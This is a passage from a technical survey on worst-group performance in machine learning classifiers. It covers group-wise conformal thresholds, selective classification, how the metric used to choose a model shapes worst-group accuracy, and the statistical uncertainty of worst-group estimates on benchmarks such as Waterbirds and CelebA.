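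Separate thresholds also require group labels. To replace them, the researchers trained a second classifier to predict the background or gender and used its predictions to assign the groups. In 30 of 34 cases, worst-group coverage stayed within two points of the result with true groups. The largest loss was 5.1 points, for ERM with CLIP features on Waterbirds. The second classifier still needs attribute labels for its training data, and predicting an attribute such as gender for each person may be unlawful. Octadion and colleagues advise against doing so if the prediction would affect decisions about individuals.

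### Equal coverage can help people unequally

Better coverage comes with larger sets. With CLIP features and ERM on Waterbirds, separate thresholds raised the mean size of the worst group's sets from 1.08 to 1.28 labels. At least 28% of those sets therefore contain both labels, and each counts as covered even though it rules nothing out. Robust training seems to reduce set size. The best robust method had smaller worst-group sets than ERM in five of the six combinations where ERM wasn't excluded, but the differences were too uncertain to rank the methods.

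Set size matters most when a person uses the set to make a decision. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue that equal coverage can increase inequality between groups in that case. If one group is harder to classify, raising its coverage requires larger sets, which help people less.

They tested this with 600 participants on three tasks: identifying a person's occupation from a photograph, identifying it from a short biography, and identifying the emotion in a voice recording. Some participants had no help, and others saw prediction sets made with a shared threshold, with a separate threshold for each age group or gender, or by a non-conformal method. The benefit to a group is the odds of a correct answer with the sets divided by the odds without them. The last column shows the largest benefit divided by the smallest, so 1 means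 the sets helped every group equally.

| Task | Gap in coverage, shared → separate | Gap in set size, shared → separate | Inequality of benefit, shared → separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 labels | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

On all three tasks, separate thresholds made coverage more equal across groups but the benefit less equal. With photographs, they raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people. The 9% decrease and several other single-group estimates are not statistically significant on their own, so the main evidence is that the pattern was the same on all three tasks.

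Cresswell and colleagues recommend making set sizes equal instead. In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found support for this on more datasets, using language models in place of human participants. More equal set sizes were associated with more equal gains in accuracy, while equal coverage often had the opposite effect. Liu, Yu and colleagues favour a method that sets thresholds by clusters of similar labels rather than by group, which narrowed the gap in set size between groups.

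Equal set size isn't enough, because two groups could both get one-label sets while the label is wrong much more often in one group. Whether equal coverage or equal set size should come first depends on the use. If a regulator or a contract requires the set to contain the true label 90% of the time for every group, separate thresholds are the obvious choice. If a doctor will choose from the set, a long list may not help. Reporting each group's coverage and mean set size, and whether the groups shared a threshold, lets readers judge both.

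### When a classifier declines to answer

Selective classification means answering only when confidence is above a threshold and leaving other cases to someone else. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested whether this also holds for the worst group, using ERM networks on five datasets.

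Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the network answered fewer questions, but worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the network answered only half of the questions, but accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. On Waterbirds, CivilComments and a set of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

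In the X-ray task, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the spurious attribute was a support device, such as the chest drain that doctors use to remove the fluid. The worst group was patients with fluid but no device. These patients may not have been diagnosed yet, so the classifier would be most useful for them.

### Why abstaining can lower accuracy

To explain the results, Jones and colleagues gave each example a signed confidence, which is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. At a threshold t, the classifier answers correctly when the signed confidence is at least t and wrongly when it is at most −t. It abstains on the examples in between, which removes the middle of the distribution.

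They proved that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the accuracy without abstentions is at least 50%, and never raises it if that accuracy is below 50%. This holds when the distribution is symmetric and left-log-concave, which means that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave below the mean, as it is for a normal distribution.

For example, suppose the signed confidence in three groups is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least 1:

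| Mean signed confidence | Accuracy on all examples | Share answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The second group improves but falls further behind the first, as on MultiNLI, and the third gets worse, as on CelebA. Setting a separate threshold for the third group wouldn't help, because every threshold leaves more wrong answers than right ones. Prediction sets are different, because raising a group's threshold always adds labels and so can't reduce its coverage.

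The theorem doesn't fully explain the results on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The worst group's distribution was skewed towards confident errors in both, and its accuracy rose and then fell even though it started above 50%.

Jones and colleagues also compared each network with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers overall but chooses which to keep at random, regardless of group. The real networks did substantially worse on the worst group. Jones and colleagues proved that matching the hypothetical network gets harder as the original accuracy gap grows. If the classifier is wrong on 40% of the worst group and 5% of everyone else, a match would require borderline cases to be at least eight times as common in the worst group, relative to its size.

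GroupDRO mostly solved the problem. Worst-group accuracy rose steadily as the network abstained more often, at about the same rate as for the imaginary network, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. GroupDRO had made the distribution of signed confidence similar across groups, which is a stronger condition than equal accuracy. A higher WGA is therefore good evidence that abstention will work better for the worst group, but it is safer to measure the effect of abstention directly.

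### Who gets an answer

Accuracy on the answered examples can look good because the classifier declined most of the difficult group. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, measured this for three vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class. They set the confidence threshold so that each model would answer about 80% of Waterbirds images. When confidence was defined as the gap between the two highest class scores, the share answered in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below the overall share.

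Using the highest class score as the confidence instead reduced this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the overall error rate among answered images by about 2 points. On NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in six contexts, the same change raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it was no better than adding random noise to the original confidence. Noise makes a classifier decline more evenly across groups because it makes the confidence less informative, so answering similar shares of images in each group isn't a sign of success by itself.

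A useful report would therefore plot each group's accuracy against the share of all examples the model answers, and give the share it answers in each group at a few points on the curve. Sahoo and colleagues leave out a group's error rate when the model answered fewer than 25 of its images, because accuracy can depend on a handful of examples at the end of the curve where the model answers the fewest.

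*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also recommends documenting what happens to the cases on which a model abstains. If a specialist reads every such X-ray, a group with few automatic answers may get better care than the others. But if these cases just wait longer, the low share of answers itself harms the group, and accuracy on the answered cases does not measure that harm.

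## Does the metric used to choose the model decide the result?

The metric used to choose the model often decides the result. Every result so far describes a model picked from several candidates, and a different way of picking could have changed the numbers. In one large experiment, stopping training at the highest average accuracy instead of the highest worst-class accuracy lowered WGA by about 13 points on average. The experiment compared selection rules by WGA alone, so it doesn't show which rule leads to good precision or calibration.

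### What researchers choose, and with which labels

Researchers have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the strength of regularization, and decide when to stop training. They normally train several versions of the network and save copies of each, called checkpoints, during training. They then compute a metric for every candidate on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test data, keep the candidate that scores best, and report its test results.

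Suppose the candidates for CelebA were the ERM and GroupDRO networks from SubpopBench, and each network scored the same on validation data as on test data. ERM scores better on average accuracy, AUROC, ECE, worst-class precision, worst-class F1 and, by 0.1 points, balanced accuracy. GroupDRO scores better on WGA and adjusted accuracy. Choosing by any of the first six metrics would select ERM and give a reported WGA of 62.6%, while choosing by either of the other two would select GroupDRO and give 89.0%.

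Which metrics are available depends on the labels. Yang and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- **Attributes known in training and validation.** GroupDRO can balance the true groups, and researchers can choose by validation WGA.
- **Attributes known in validation only.** JTT works this way. *Just Train Twice* (2021), the paper that introduced it, assumes a small validation set with group labels for tuning.
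- **Attributes never known.** Nobody can compute WGA on the validation set, and the closest available metric is worst-class accuracy, the lowest of the classes' recalls.

GroupDRO's WGA on CelebA falls from 89.0% to 68.3% in the third setting, partly because the training set also loses its group labels. When Yang and colleagues removed only the validation set's group labels and chose models by worst-class accuracy, WGA fell by less than two points on average across methods.

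### Fourteen stopping rules

To compare rules for the third setting, Yang and colleagues recorded validation metrics throughout training for many methods on each dataset. For each rule, they found the checkpoint at which it would have stopped, and compared that checkpoint's test WGA with the best available. The table shows how many points of WGA seven of the 14 rules lost. (The six-dataset figure for ECE is calculated from the results for each dataset.)

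| Rule for stopping | Six datasets | All twelve | CelebA | CheXpert | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 2.7 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Highest worst-class F1 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Highest AUROC | 8.4 | 6.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
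| Highest average accuracy | 15.0 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 7.2 |
| Lowest ECE | 17.4 | 17.9 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 11.0 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best rule, or tied for best, on 10 of the 12 datasets. But the results behind the averages varied a lot. On CheXpert, the loss from using average accuracy had a standard deviation of 24.9 points.

Average accuracy looks less harmful as a selection metric over all twelve datasets than over six. Three of the other six have classes of equal or nearly equal size, and on those three, selecting by average accuracy lost exactly as much as selecting by balanced accuracy, between 0.9 and 4.5 points. Much of average accuracy's 15-point loss therefore seems to come from rare classes rather than spurious attributes.

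### Why some rules choose badly

Worst-class accuracy works well because it is closely related to WGA. A class's recall is a weighted mean of its groups' accuracies, so WGA can't be higher than worst-class accuracy. If the groups within each class have similar accuracies, the two metrics are almost equal, which fits the loss of only 0.1 points on MIMICNotes. On CelebA, few blond people are men, so accuracy on blond men barely affects the blond class's recall.

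Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy can fail completely when the attribute predicts both classes well. In CXRMultisite, the imaginary classifier that only detects the hospital has a worst-class accuracy of 90% and a WGA of 0%, so it would rank above a classifier that was right 80% of the time in every group. All 14 selection rules lost between 6.2 and 10.0 points on this dataset.

Choosing a model by average accuracy favors networks that seldom predict a rare class, and networks that use the spurious attribute if the validation data keep its correlation with the class. It can also lead early stopping to end training too soon, as *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) describes. The paper's Waterbirds network learned the background first. As the network began to rely on the background less, accuracy on the common groups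 and average accuracy both fell before recovering, and early stopping could end training during that dip.

They measure the cost with a ratio they call the price of unawareness:

price of unawareness = best test WGA of any candidate / test WGA of the candidate with the highest average validation accuracy

If the best candidate reached 80% and average accuracy chose one with 60%, the ratio would be 1.33. Their candidates differed in hyperparameters, which Yang and colleagues' stopping experiment didn't vary. On Waterbirds, the versions of JTT and two other robust methods with the highest average validation accuracy had a WGA about the same as ERM's or lower. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports a similar result on CelebA, where many methods that infer groups did worse than ERM when average validation accuracy was used to choose the version.

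AUROC is a poor metric for choosing a checkpoint with high WGA because it ignores the threshold. The 8.4-point loss may overstate the harm for anyone who plans to adjust the threshold after choosing a checkpoint.

ECE is the worst rule in the table because a network can be well calibrated without being able to tell the classes apart.

These explanations and the experiment all treat WGA as the goal, so the result is partly circular: the rule most similar to WGA gives the best WGA. On CelebA and MIMICNotes, methods with a higher WGA tended to have lower precision and worse calibration, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest worst-class accuracy could easily make both worse. Yang and colleagues don't report the precision or ECE of the checkpoints each rule chose, so a hospital that cares most about false alarms can't conclude from the table that average accuracy is a bad rule for it to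 use.

### Guessing the groups

A model can also be chosen by its accuracy on groups inferred in the validation set. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) groups validation examples by their true label and the prediction of a deliberately biased classifier, then averages the model's accuracies on these inferred groups. If the biased classifier relies on the background, the waterbirds it classifies as landbirds will mostly be waterbirds on land. The average is then close to adjusted accuracy, and the minimum over the inferred groups approximates WGA.

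*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* infers groups from the mistakes a network makes early in training. During training, the lowest accuracy among these inferred groups had a rank correlation with true WGA of 0.92 on CelebA and 0.87 on Waterbirds, but only 0.43 on a set of handwritten digits. On the digits, ERM already had a WGA of 93.9%, so early mistakes revealed less about the minority group. The method is therefore less reliable when the spurious attribute does little harm, though it is also least needed then.

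Using inferred groups to choose a model doesn't always work better than using worst-class accuracy. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) chose among class-balancing methods using WGA, worst-class accuracy and a score based on groups inferred with a biased classifier. Worst-class accuracy chose the same method as WGA on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The inferred-group score also matched WGA's choice on CelebA and CivilComments, but on Waterbirds it chose a method with a WGA of 79.9% instead of the one with 81.1%.

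### When stopping changes the verdict on a method

The main experiments by LaBonte and colleagues show how much can depend on when training stops. They finetuned pretrained networks with balanced classes and deliberately didn't stop early. On CelebA, they trained for about three times the standard number of steps.

Upsampling draws examples of the rare class more often. When networks were trained this way on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended no higher than without balancing. Giving the rare class more weight in the loss had the same effect. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted to the smallest group. On CelebA, upsampling draws each photograph of a blond person, including the few blond men, 5.7 times as often as each photograph of a person who isn't blond.

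Discarding examples from the larger class avoided the collapse on both datasets, but it lowered WGA on Waterbirds. Matching the number of waterbirds required removing 70% of the landbirds, which left only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

Idrissi and colleagues had earlier obtained good results with upsampling on the same datasets, after tuning it extensively with group labels. LaBonte and colleagues find that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse. Whether upsampling works therefore depends partly on having group labels to decide when to stop training.

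### Choosing a network by what it can become

If a researcher plans to replace the last layer anyway, as DFR does, the accuracy of the old last layer may be a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, therefore choose after the replacement:

1. Save checkpoints at fixed points in training, plus the one with the highest validation WGA.
2. Freeze each network and fit a new last layer on the validation data, giving every group equal weight.
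3. Keep the combination with the highest validation WGA.

On Waterbirds, four versions of the first training stage produced WGA between 68.95% and 81.15% before the last layer was replaced, a spread of 12.20 points. Afterwards the spread was 1.25 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The version that started lowest finished at 90.60%, slightly ahead of one that had started almost ten points higher. WGA before the replacement was therefore a poor predictor of the final classifier's WGA.

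On CelebA, WGA was 86.94% with a single checkpoint, 89.31% when choosing among several from fixed points in training, and 89.87% when choosing among several from random points. Only the set of candidates changed, so the comparison is stronger evidence for having several checkpoints to choose from than for ranking them after the replacement.

The ranking can also favour an overfitted layer, because Wang and colleagues fit each final layer on the full validation set and then compute its WGA on the same images. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by splitting the validation set, using one part to fit the last layer and the other to choose among the fitted layers. This leaves fewer examples for each step, which matters when the smallest group is already small.

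### Using more than one number

Choosing a model by WGA doesn't always give the highest test WGA. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) combines image classes with artistic styles to create datasets with many groups. On a dataset of textures with 16 or more groups, choosing hyperparameters by the mean accuracy of the three worst groups gave a higher test WGA than choosing by WGA itself. With 64 groups, even choosing by average accuracy gave a slightly higher test WGA. The worst group's accuracy was often close to zero or very noisy, so it did little to distinguish good hyperparameters from bad ones.

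*ShakyPrepend* (2026) supports this with simulated data. Tuning by worst-group loss improved the worst group when each run had 26,000 training points, but with only 260, overall loss was often a more reliable guide.

A paper can also use different metrics for different selection decisions. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) chooses one hyperparameter by validation WGA and the stopping point by the lowest mean loss. This doesn't guarantee a good compromise, as one variant chosen this way had a mean accuracy of 89.9% but a WGA of 18.5%.

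None of these experiments sets a minimum for precision or a maximum for calibration error, although such a rule would be simple to apply. On MIMICNotes, for example, GroupDRO has a higher WGA than ERM and LISA, but its worst-class precision is only 25.7%. A rule that chose the model with the highest WGA among those with a worst-class precision of at least 30% would select LISA instead. Anyone using this rule would have to justify the 30%, but choosing by WGA alone also involves a judgment that any level of precision is acceptable.

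### What a paper should disclose

A paper should state the rule used for every choice, including when to stop training, and how many candidates were compared under that rule. If all the metrics were also saved for each checkpoint, readers could see which checkpoint they would get with another rule.

A paper should also say which group labels it used and what for. "No group labels in training" can mean that a method used validation labels only to choose the model, or that it also used them to fit part of the classifier. The difference can be large. In *ProME*, fitting the last layer on validation data instead of training data raised WGA on Waterbirds from 73.8% to 92.5%, with balanced groups in both cases. On CelebA, which has many more training examples in its smallest group, the same change added only 1.8 points. Wang and colleagues' main results table shows how each method uses labels,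 which makes the comparison easier to interpret.

Finally, a paper should say whether test data influenced any choice. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* discloses that it used test WGA to pick the better of two network depths in its experiments on individual components. The effect is probably small on Waterbirds, where the two depths average 87.8% and 86.8% and the standard version scores 88.0% in those experiments. But picking the best of many candidates this way could inflate WGA much more, and the same test images couldn't be used to measure the inflation.

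## How much of a difference in a worst-group metric is noise?

On the standard image datasets, a difference of two or three points in worst-group accuracy is often noise, because the worst group can be very small. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so at 90% accuracy the 95% confidence interval is about ±4.4 points. The plus-or-minus figures in most papers are narrower because they cover only the variation between training runs. Even a precise result may not hold on other data, since benchmarks often rank the same methods differently.

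### The sampling error of a small group

If a classifier is right on a share p of n test images from a group, an approximate 95% interval for its accuracy on new images from that group is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Group | Test images | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++, average group | 49 | ±8.4 points |
| CelebA, blond men | 180 | ±4.4 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on either background | 642 | ±2.3 |
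| Waterbirds, landbirds on either background | 2,255 | ±1.2 |
| CelebA, non-blond women | 9,767 | ±0.6 |

(*ExMap* (2024) and *HSFM* (2026) also list 180 blond men. The NICO++ figure divides the 17,483 test images that Yang and colleagues list by 360 groups, which are 60 classes in 6 contexts.)

The field's main results are too large to be noise. On CelebA, for example, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy is 41 points higher than ERM's. But its lead over DFR on the same dataset is only 0.6 points, which amounts to classifying about one more photograph of a blond man correctly.

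The simple formula fails when a group is tiny or its accuracy is close to 100%. If a classifier gets all 15 images in a group right, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 80% to 100% in that case. For 162 correct out of 180, it runs from 84.7% to 93.6%, close to the simple formula's result.

Validation sets have the same problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared robust methods using small validation sets that kept a strong spurious correlation, and concluded that minority examples were too scarce for reliable model selection.

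### What the spread over training runs leaves out

Papers usually report the spread across three to five copies of a network, trained from different random seeds and tested on the same images. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), for example, gives 95% intervals for CelebA of ±1.96 times the standard deviation over five runs, divided by √5. (With only five runs, the multiplier should be 2.78.) Enough runs would make such an interval arbitrarily narrow, but it would still leave out the uncertainty from testing on only 180 blond men.

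To see what is missing, let q be the share of training runs that classify a given image correctly. If runs make their errors on different images independently, the sampling variance splits into two parts:

p(1 − p)/n = (mean of q(1 − q))/n + (variance of q)/n

Noise in a worst-group metric comes from variation between runs and from which images happen to be in the test set. The spread across runs doesn't include the second source.

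Suppose that of 180 images, every run classifies 153 correctly and 9 incorrectly, and the other 18 are a coin flip each time. Average accuracy is 90%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs, so three runs give an interval of about ±1.3 points by the formula above. The test sample adds a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which more runs don't reduce, so the full interval for three runs is about ±4.0 points.

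Some evidence suggests that ordinary training behaves like this. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that seeds that did unusually well on one test set did no better than average on another. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that random starting weights cause much less variation than how the data are split into training and test sets. In the coverage study by Octadion and colleagues, worst-group coverage on Waterbirds with separate thresholds varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points between seeds and by 2.1 to 3.6 points between splits of the evaluation data. They retrained only the last layer there, which probably kept the variation between seeds low.

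Training can also be the larger source of noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language models, variation between runs was about twice the sampling error on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Robust training can be unstable too. GroupDRO's WGA on CXRMultisite had a standard deviation of 13.7 points over three runs. So a paper needs to report both sampling error and variation between runs.

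### Why the lowest of several estimates is too low

Suppose a classifier is exactly 90% accurate on each of four groups, and the test set has 180 images of each. Its true WGA is 90%. But the four measured accuracies will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and WGA picks out the unluckiest. The expected minimum of k independent normal estimates with standard deviation σ is

true value − c(k) × σ

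where c is 0.56 for two groups, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.16 for five. The measured WGA in this example would therefore average about 87.7%.

The bias nearly disappears when one group is far worse than the rest, as blond men are for ERM on CelebA, because chance then rarely changes which group is lowest. It is largest when the groups are equally accurate, which is the goal of robust training. Measured WGA therefore slightly understates the gain from a method that succeeds. With CelebA's actual group sizes, the understatement would be about one point.

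Noise lowers measured WGA much more when there are many small groups. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80% on each of 360 groups, with 49 images per group, its measured WGA would average about 62%.

This bias accounts for most of the shortfall in worst-group coverage that remained when Octadion and colleagues gave each group its own threshold. The lowest coverage among the four groups was 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points below their mean. When they simulated a procedure that was exactly valid in every group, its worst-group coverage averaged 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, close to the observed 86.6% and 88.0%.

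Checking whether the same group is always the worst can help reveal the bias. One group had the lowest coverage in 85% to 100% of ERM evaluations with a shared threshold, but no group was lowest in more than 41% with separate thresholds.

The same problem arises in drug trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated trials of a drug that fails in one subgroup. That subgroup had the worst estimate in only 51% of trials, and the usual 95% interval for whichever subgroup had the worst estimate contained its true effect in 81% of trials. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes corrections based on resampling, and notes that an unrestricted search for the most extreme subgroup tends to select the smallest subgroups allowed.

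### Bootstrapping within groups

Most metrics have no interval formula as simple as the one for accuracy. The bootstrap works for nearly all of them:

1. From each group's n test images, draw n with replacement, so that some images appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute the metric on the redrawn images.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

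Resampling within groups keeps the group sizes fixed, which suits Waterbirds, where the designers chose the mix of groups. If the mix is a sample from a population, as in hospital data, resampling from the whole attribute group is better because the number of positives then varies too. With several training runs, each repetition can resample the runs first and then the images.

The sample size for precision is the number of positive predictions, so it depends on the classifier. On the CelebA test set, the group accuracies estimated earlier imply that ERM labels about 260 men blond and GroupDRO about 690. The margin is therefore about ±6 points for ERM, whose precision is 43%, and ±3 points for GroupDRO, whose precision is 24%. A classifier that makes very few positive predictions can leave too small a sample to estimate precision usefully.

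AUROC needs enough examples of both classes. CelebA's men form 1.4 million pairs of a blond and a non-blond man, but only 180 blond men appear in them, so the pairs are far from independent. In small groups, a bootstrap sample may contain no positives at all. This happens about 5% of the time if a large group has three positives. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) skips such samples. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), whose software package *meval* compares medical classifiers across patient groups, instead redraw positives and negatives separately when examples are few. They also warn that DeLong's method, the usual formula for AUROC intervals, is unreliable for groups of 50 or fewer. (ECE has the further problem that small samples push it upwards.)

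Bootstrapping a minimum such as WGA biases it further downward. The measured accuracies already contain noise, and resampling the images adds more. In the example with four equal groups, the true WGA is 90%, measured WGA averages 87.7%, and WGA in the bootstrap samples averages about 86.7%.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that noise can inflate measures of the differences between groups. They simulated 100 groups with the same true accuracy and computed bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups. In 1,000 trials, the ordinary 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero. Intervals corrected for both the sampling noise and the noise added by the bootstrap contained it more than 99% of the time. On a real income dataset, the ordinary intervals showed a clear difference in recall between racial groups and between age groups, while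 the corrected ones were compatible with no difference.

A simpler solution for WGA is to compute a 98.75% interval for each of the four groups, so that all four contain the true accuracies at least 95% of the time. The true WGA then lies between the smallest lower end and the smallest upper end. For GroupDRO on CelebA, the estimated accuracies are 89% for non-blond women and 92% for blond men. The women's interval is about 88% to 90% and the men's about 85% to 96%, so the true WGA is between about 85% and 90%. The lower end comes from the blond men, even though their measured accuracy isn't the lowest.

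### Comparing two models on the same images

One model can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. Both models classify the same images, and the hard ones tend to be hard for both, so much of the sampling error cancels in the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) therefore both recommend paired comparisons, which estimate the difference more precisely from the same data.

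Only the images on which the models disagree matter, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains in describing McNemar's test. Let b be the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose two models classify 162 and 153 of the 180 blond men correctly, a difference of 5 points. Treating the results as independent gives a 95% margin of error of ±6.8 points for that difference.

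| Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Margin for the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | ±3.9 points | 0.02 |
| 22 | 13 | ±6.4 points | 0.18 |

The accuracies are the same in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that one model is better. A reader who has only the published accuracies can't tell which row applies, so it would help if researchers released their models' predictions for each image.

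The same reasoning shows how many images a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between models that disagree on a share d of images, the number is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

If the models disagree on 8% of images, detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,560 images. With 180 images, the smallest reliably detectable difference is almost six points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a common shortcut for this calculation gives only about half the required sample size when the models are close.

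McNemar's test compares the models on one group at a time, so it doesn't apply directly to WGA if the models have different worst groups, as ERM and GroupDRO seem to on CelebA. One can test each group separately, with a correction for the number of tests, or bootstrap the difference in WGA by computing both models' WGA on the same resampled images. The biases in the two WGA estimates cancel only partly, because the bias is larger for the classifier with more even accuracy across groups.

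### Groups that nobody has labelled

All of these methods require group labels. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate worst-case performance without a list of groups. The user picks a set of attributes Z, such as age and income, and a minimum share α of the population. The method estimates the highest average loss over all subpopulations that can be defined using Z and meet that minimum.

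This turns out to be the average loss over the worst share α, after replacing each example's loss with the expected loss for its value of Z. Suppose the error rate depends on Z like this:

| Share of the population | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5% |
| 15% | 20% |
| 5% | 60% |

For α = 10%, the worst subpopulation contains the whole last row and a third of the middle one, so its error rate is (5 × 60% + 5 × 20%)/10 = 40%. For α = 20%, it is 30%. One can also set the highest acceptable error rate and find the smallest α at which the model meets it. If the highest acceptable error rate is 25%, the smallest α is also 25%, so every subpopulation that makes up at least a quarter of the data has an error rate of 25% or less.

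The expected losses are unknown, so Li and colleagues estimate them in two stages. They train a second model on one part of the data to predict the loss from Z. On the rest, they find the share α of examples with the highest predicted loss and correct the predictions using the losses observed there. The result is essentially the average observed loss in that share. They use separate losses to choose the subpopulation and to measure it, so the estimate avoids the bias of choosing a group because its observed loss happened to be high. But if the second model predicts losses poorly, it will miss the worst subpopulation and the estimate will be too low.

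The choice of Z matters even more. If Z included the whole image and its label, a classifier with a 10% error rate could have a worst tenth made up entirely of its mistakes, which wouldn't be informative. If Z left out anything related to the background, the method couldn't find waterbirds on land. Li and colleagues suggest setting α from known groups. For data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they chose 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

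### Benchmarks that disagree

More test images would make WGA estimates on Waterbirds more precise, but not more relevant to other datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared the WGA figures that Yang and colleagues published for different datasets. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second-worst on NICO++.

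Some of this disagreement may be noise. When Bell and colleagues retrained the methods, LISA scored highest on Waterbirds, with 87.0%, and at least three others were within 2.2 points of it. The NICO++ scores they list, 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, equal 15, 16 and 17 correct predictions out of 45, which would fit three runs on a group of 15 images. If the scores were produced that way, the best method on NICO++ beat GroupDRO by two predictions out of 45.

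Bell and colleagues point to a different cause, which is that the benchmarks measure different things. They propose that a valid benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three criteria:

- **ERM failure.** An ERM network should be much less accurate on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different WGAs.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks more than with dissimilar ones.

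The third criterion requires a measure of similarity. They use K, which compares how well two networks predict the labels of the worst group in the test set:

K = log [likelihood under a group-reweighted network / likelihood under an ERM network]

A high K means that discouraging a model from using the attribute helps a lot, so the spurious correlation is a main source of difficulty. Convergent validity measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference between their K values grows.

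| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM's group accuracies | Spread of WGA across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 points | 13.9 points | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

(The spreads are standard deviations.) ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ordinary photographs, fails all three criteria, and MultiNLI fails the third. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so its difficulty comes mostly from something other than a spurious correlation, perhaps from combinations of object and context that are missing from the training data. This makes it less surprising that a method designed to remove a spurious correlation does badly on it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* makes a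 related criticism of many popular robustness benchmarks, where ERM often does best because the test data don't include a harmful change in the spurious correlation.

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest computing K and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In their test, this did better on six of eight datasets than choosing the method with the best average WGA over all benchmarks, but some margins were tiny. On CelebA, the WGA was 87.41% against 87.22%, which matches one more correct prediction out of 540 (three runs on the 180 blond men). The idea is sensible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

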